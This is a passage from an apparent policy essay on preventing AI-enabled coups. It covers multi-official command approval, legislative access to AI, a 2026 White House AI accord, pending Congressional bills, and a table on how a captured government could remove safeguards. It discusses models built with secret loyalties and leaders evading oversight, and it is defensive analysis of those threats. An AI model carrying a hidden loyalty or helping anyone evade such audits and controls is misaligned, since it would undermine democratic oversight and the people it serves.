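Davidson and colleagues want military commands organised so that no one person can direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need approval from several senior ones, and judges might have a veto. This would counteract the danger Torges describes, that a few officers could control a large share of a country's aircraft. It would also slow orders in a conventional war, so a government might require the extra approvals only when forces operate inside the country.

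If the leader can dismiss these officials at will, the arrangement has the same weakness as Betts and Waxman's certificates. Davidson and colleagues suggest that, in a centralised national AI project, appointing or removing top officials could require the legislature's approval. That would prevent a leader from trying one official after another, unless the leader had also captured the legislature.

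They also want legislatures and courts to have access to advanced AI. Many people, including representatives of every party, could use systems for planning and political strategy. Access to military systems would remain limited, but several government bodies would oversee them. With equally good AI, a small parliamentary staff could examine a long emergency decree in an hour, and a court could search it for unexplained powers.

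Shared access to AI systems would help most against a gradual executive takeover, because the people who could object would understand it sooner. It would have almost no effect on a launch that took minutes. If the executive supplied the systems, it could switch them off, so a parliament would need its own contract and budget. Even then, a captured majority could cut off the opposition's access.

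### The White House accord and the bills before Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The risks Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other computer systems without permission.

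That list does not include misuse by a company's own leaders, but the accord might still help to prevent it. Checking a model's alignment could reveal a planted loyalty, and a chief executive would find it harder to silence auditors who reported to independent directors. The accord, as Mascellino describes it, contains nothing that would restrain a head of government. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The White House has given companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

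Hashim and colleagues also describe three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Bill | Status | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
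| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Least prescriptive of the three |

The original FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, focused on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

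The bills could make it harder for a company executive to build a hidden loyalty into a model, especially if evaluators worked inside the company and had enough access to detect it. They offer less protection against a president, because the president can fire the commerce secretary. A captured executive branch could approve a model that was loyal to the president and block a competitor's. An independent regulator, or a requirement to share test results with members of both parties in Congress, would make this harder to hide.

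### How easily a leader could remove the safeguards

The table applies the four questions to two nuclear safeguards and two AI ones.

| Safeguard | Whose consent it adds | What it blocks | Cost | Could a captured government remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second official | The defence secretary and attorney general, in Betts and Waxman's version | A rash or forged order for a first strike | Probably minutes | Yes, the president could replace the officials |
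| Congressional authorisation | Majorities in both chambers | A lawful first strike by a president who has not captured Congress | Hours or days, and the loss of surprise | Yes, a captured Congress could approve the strike or repeal the law |
| Multiple AI suppliers | None, unless models from several suppliers must agree | A secret loyalty in one supplier's model | Higher costs and possibly more wrongly blocked orders | Yes, the executive could choose a single supplier |
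| Loyalty audits | The auditor's, if deployment requires approval | A secret loyalty, but not open obedience | Delay before deployment | Yes, the executive could exempt military systems or restrict access |

Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but think some would be hard for the leader to remove alone. They give the example of contracts, which a government cannot rewrite without the supplier's agreement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this protection is limited, because the government turned to another supplier, OpenAI, within hours. However, OpenAI said it kept similar limits.

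They also argue that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. An executive who could make an AI system secretly loyal to them in an afternoon might be tempted, but would be less likely to try if they had to deceive several teams and an outside auditor. This is a good reason to adopt safeguards even if a determined leader could eventually remove them. The argument applies less well to a president who already has sole authority over an arsenal.
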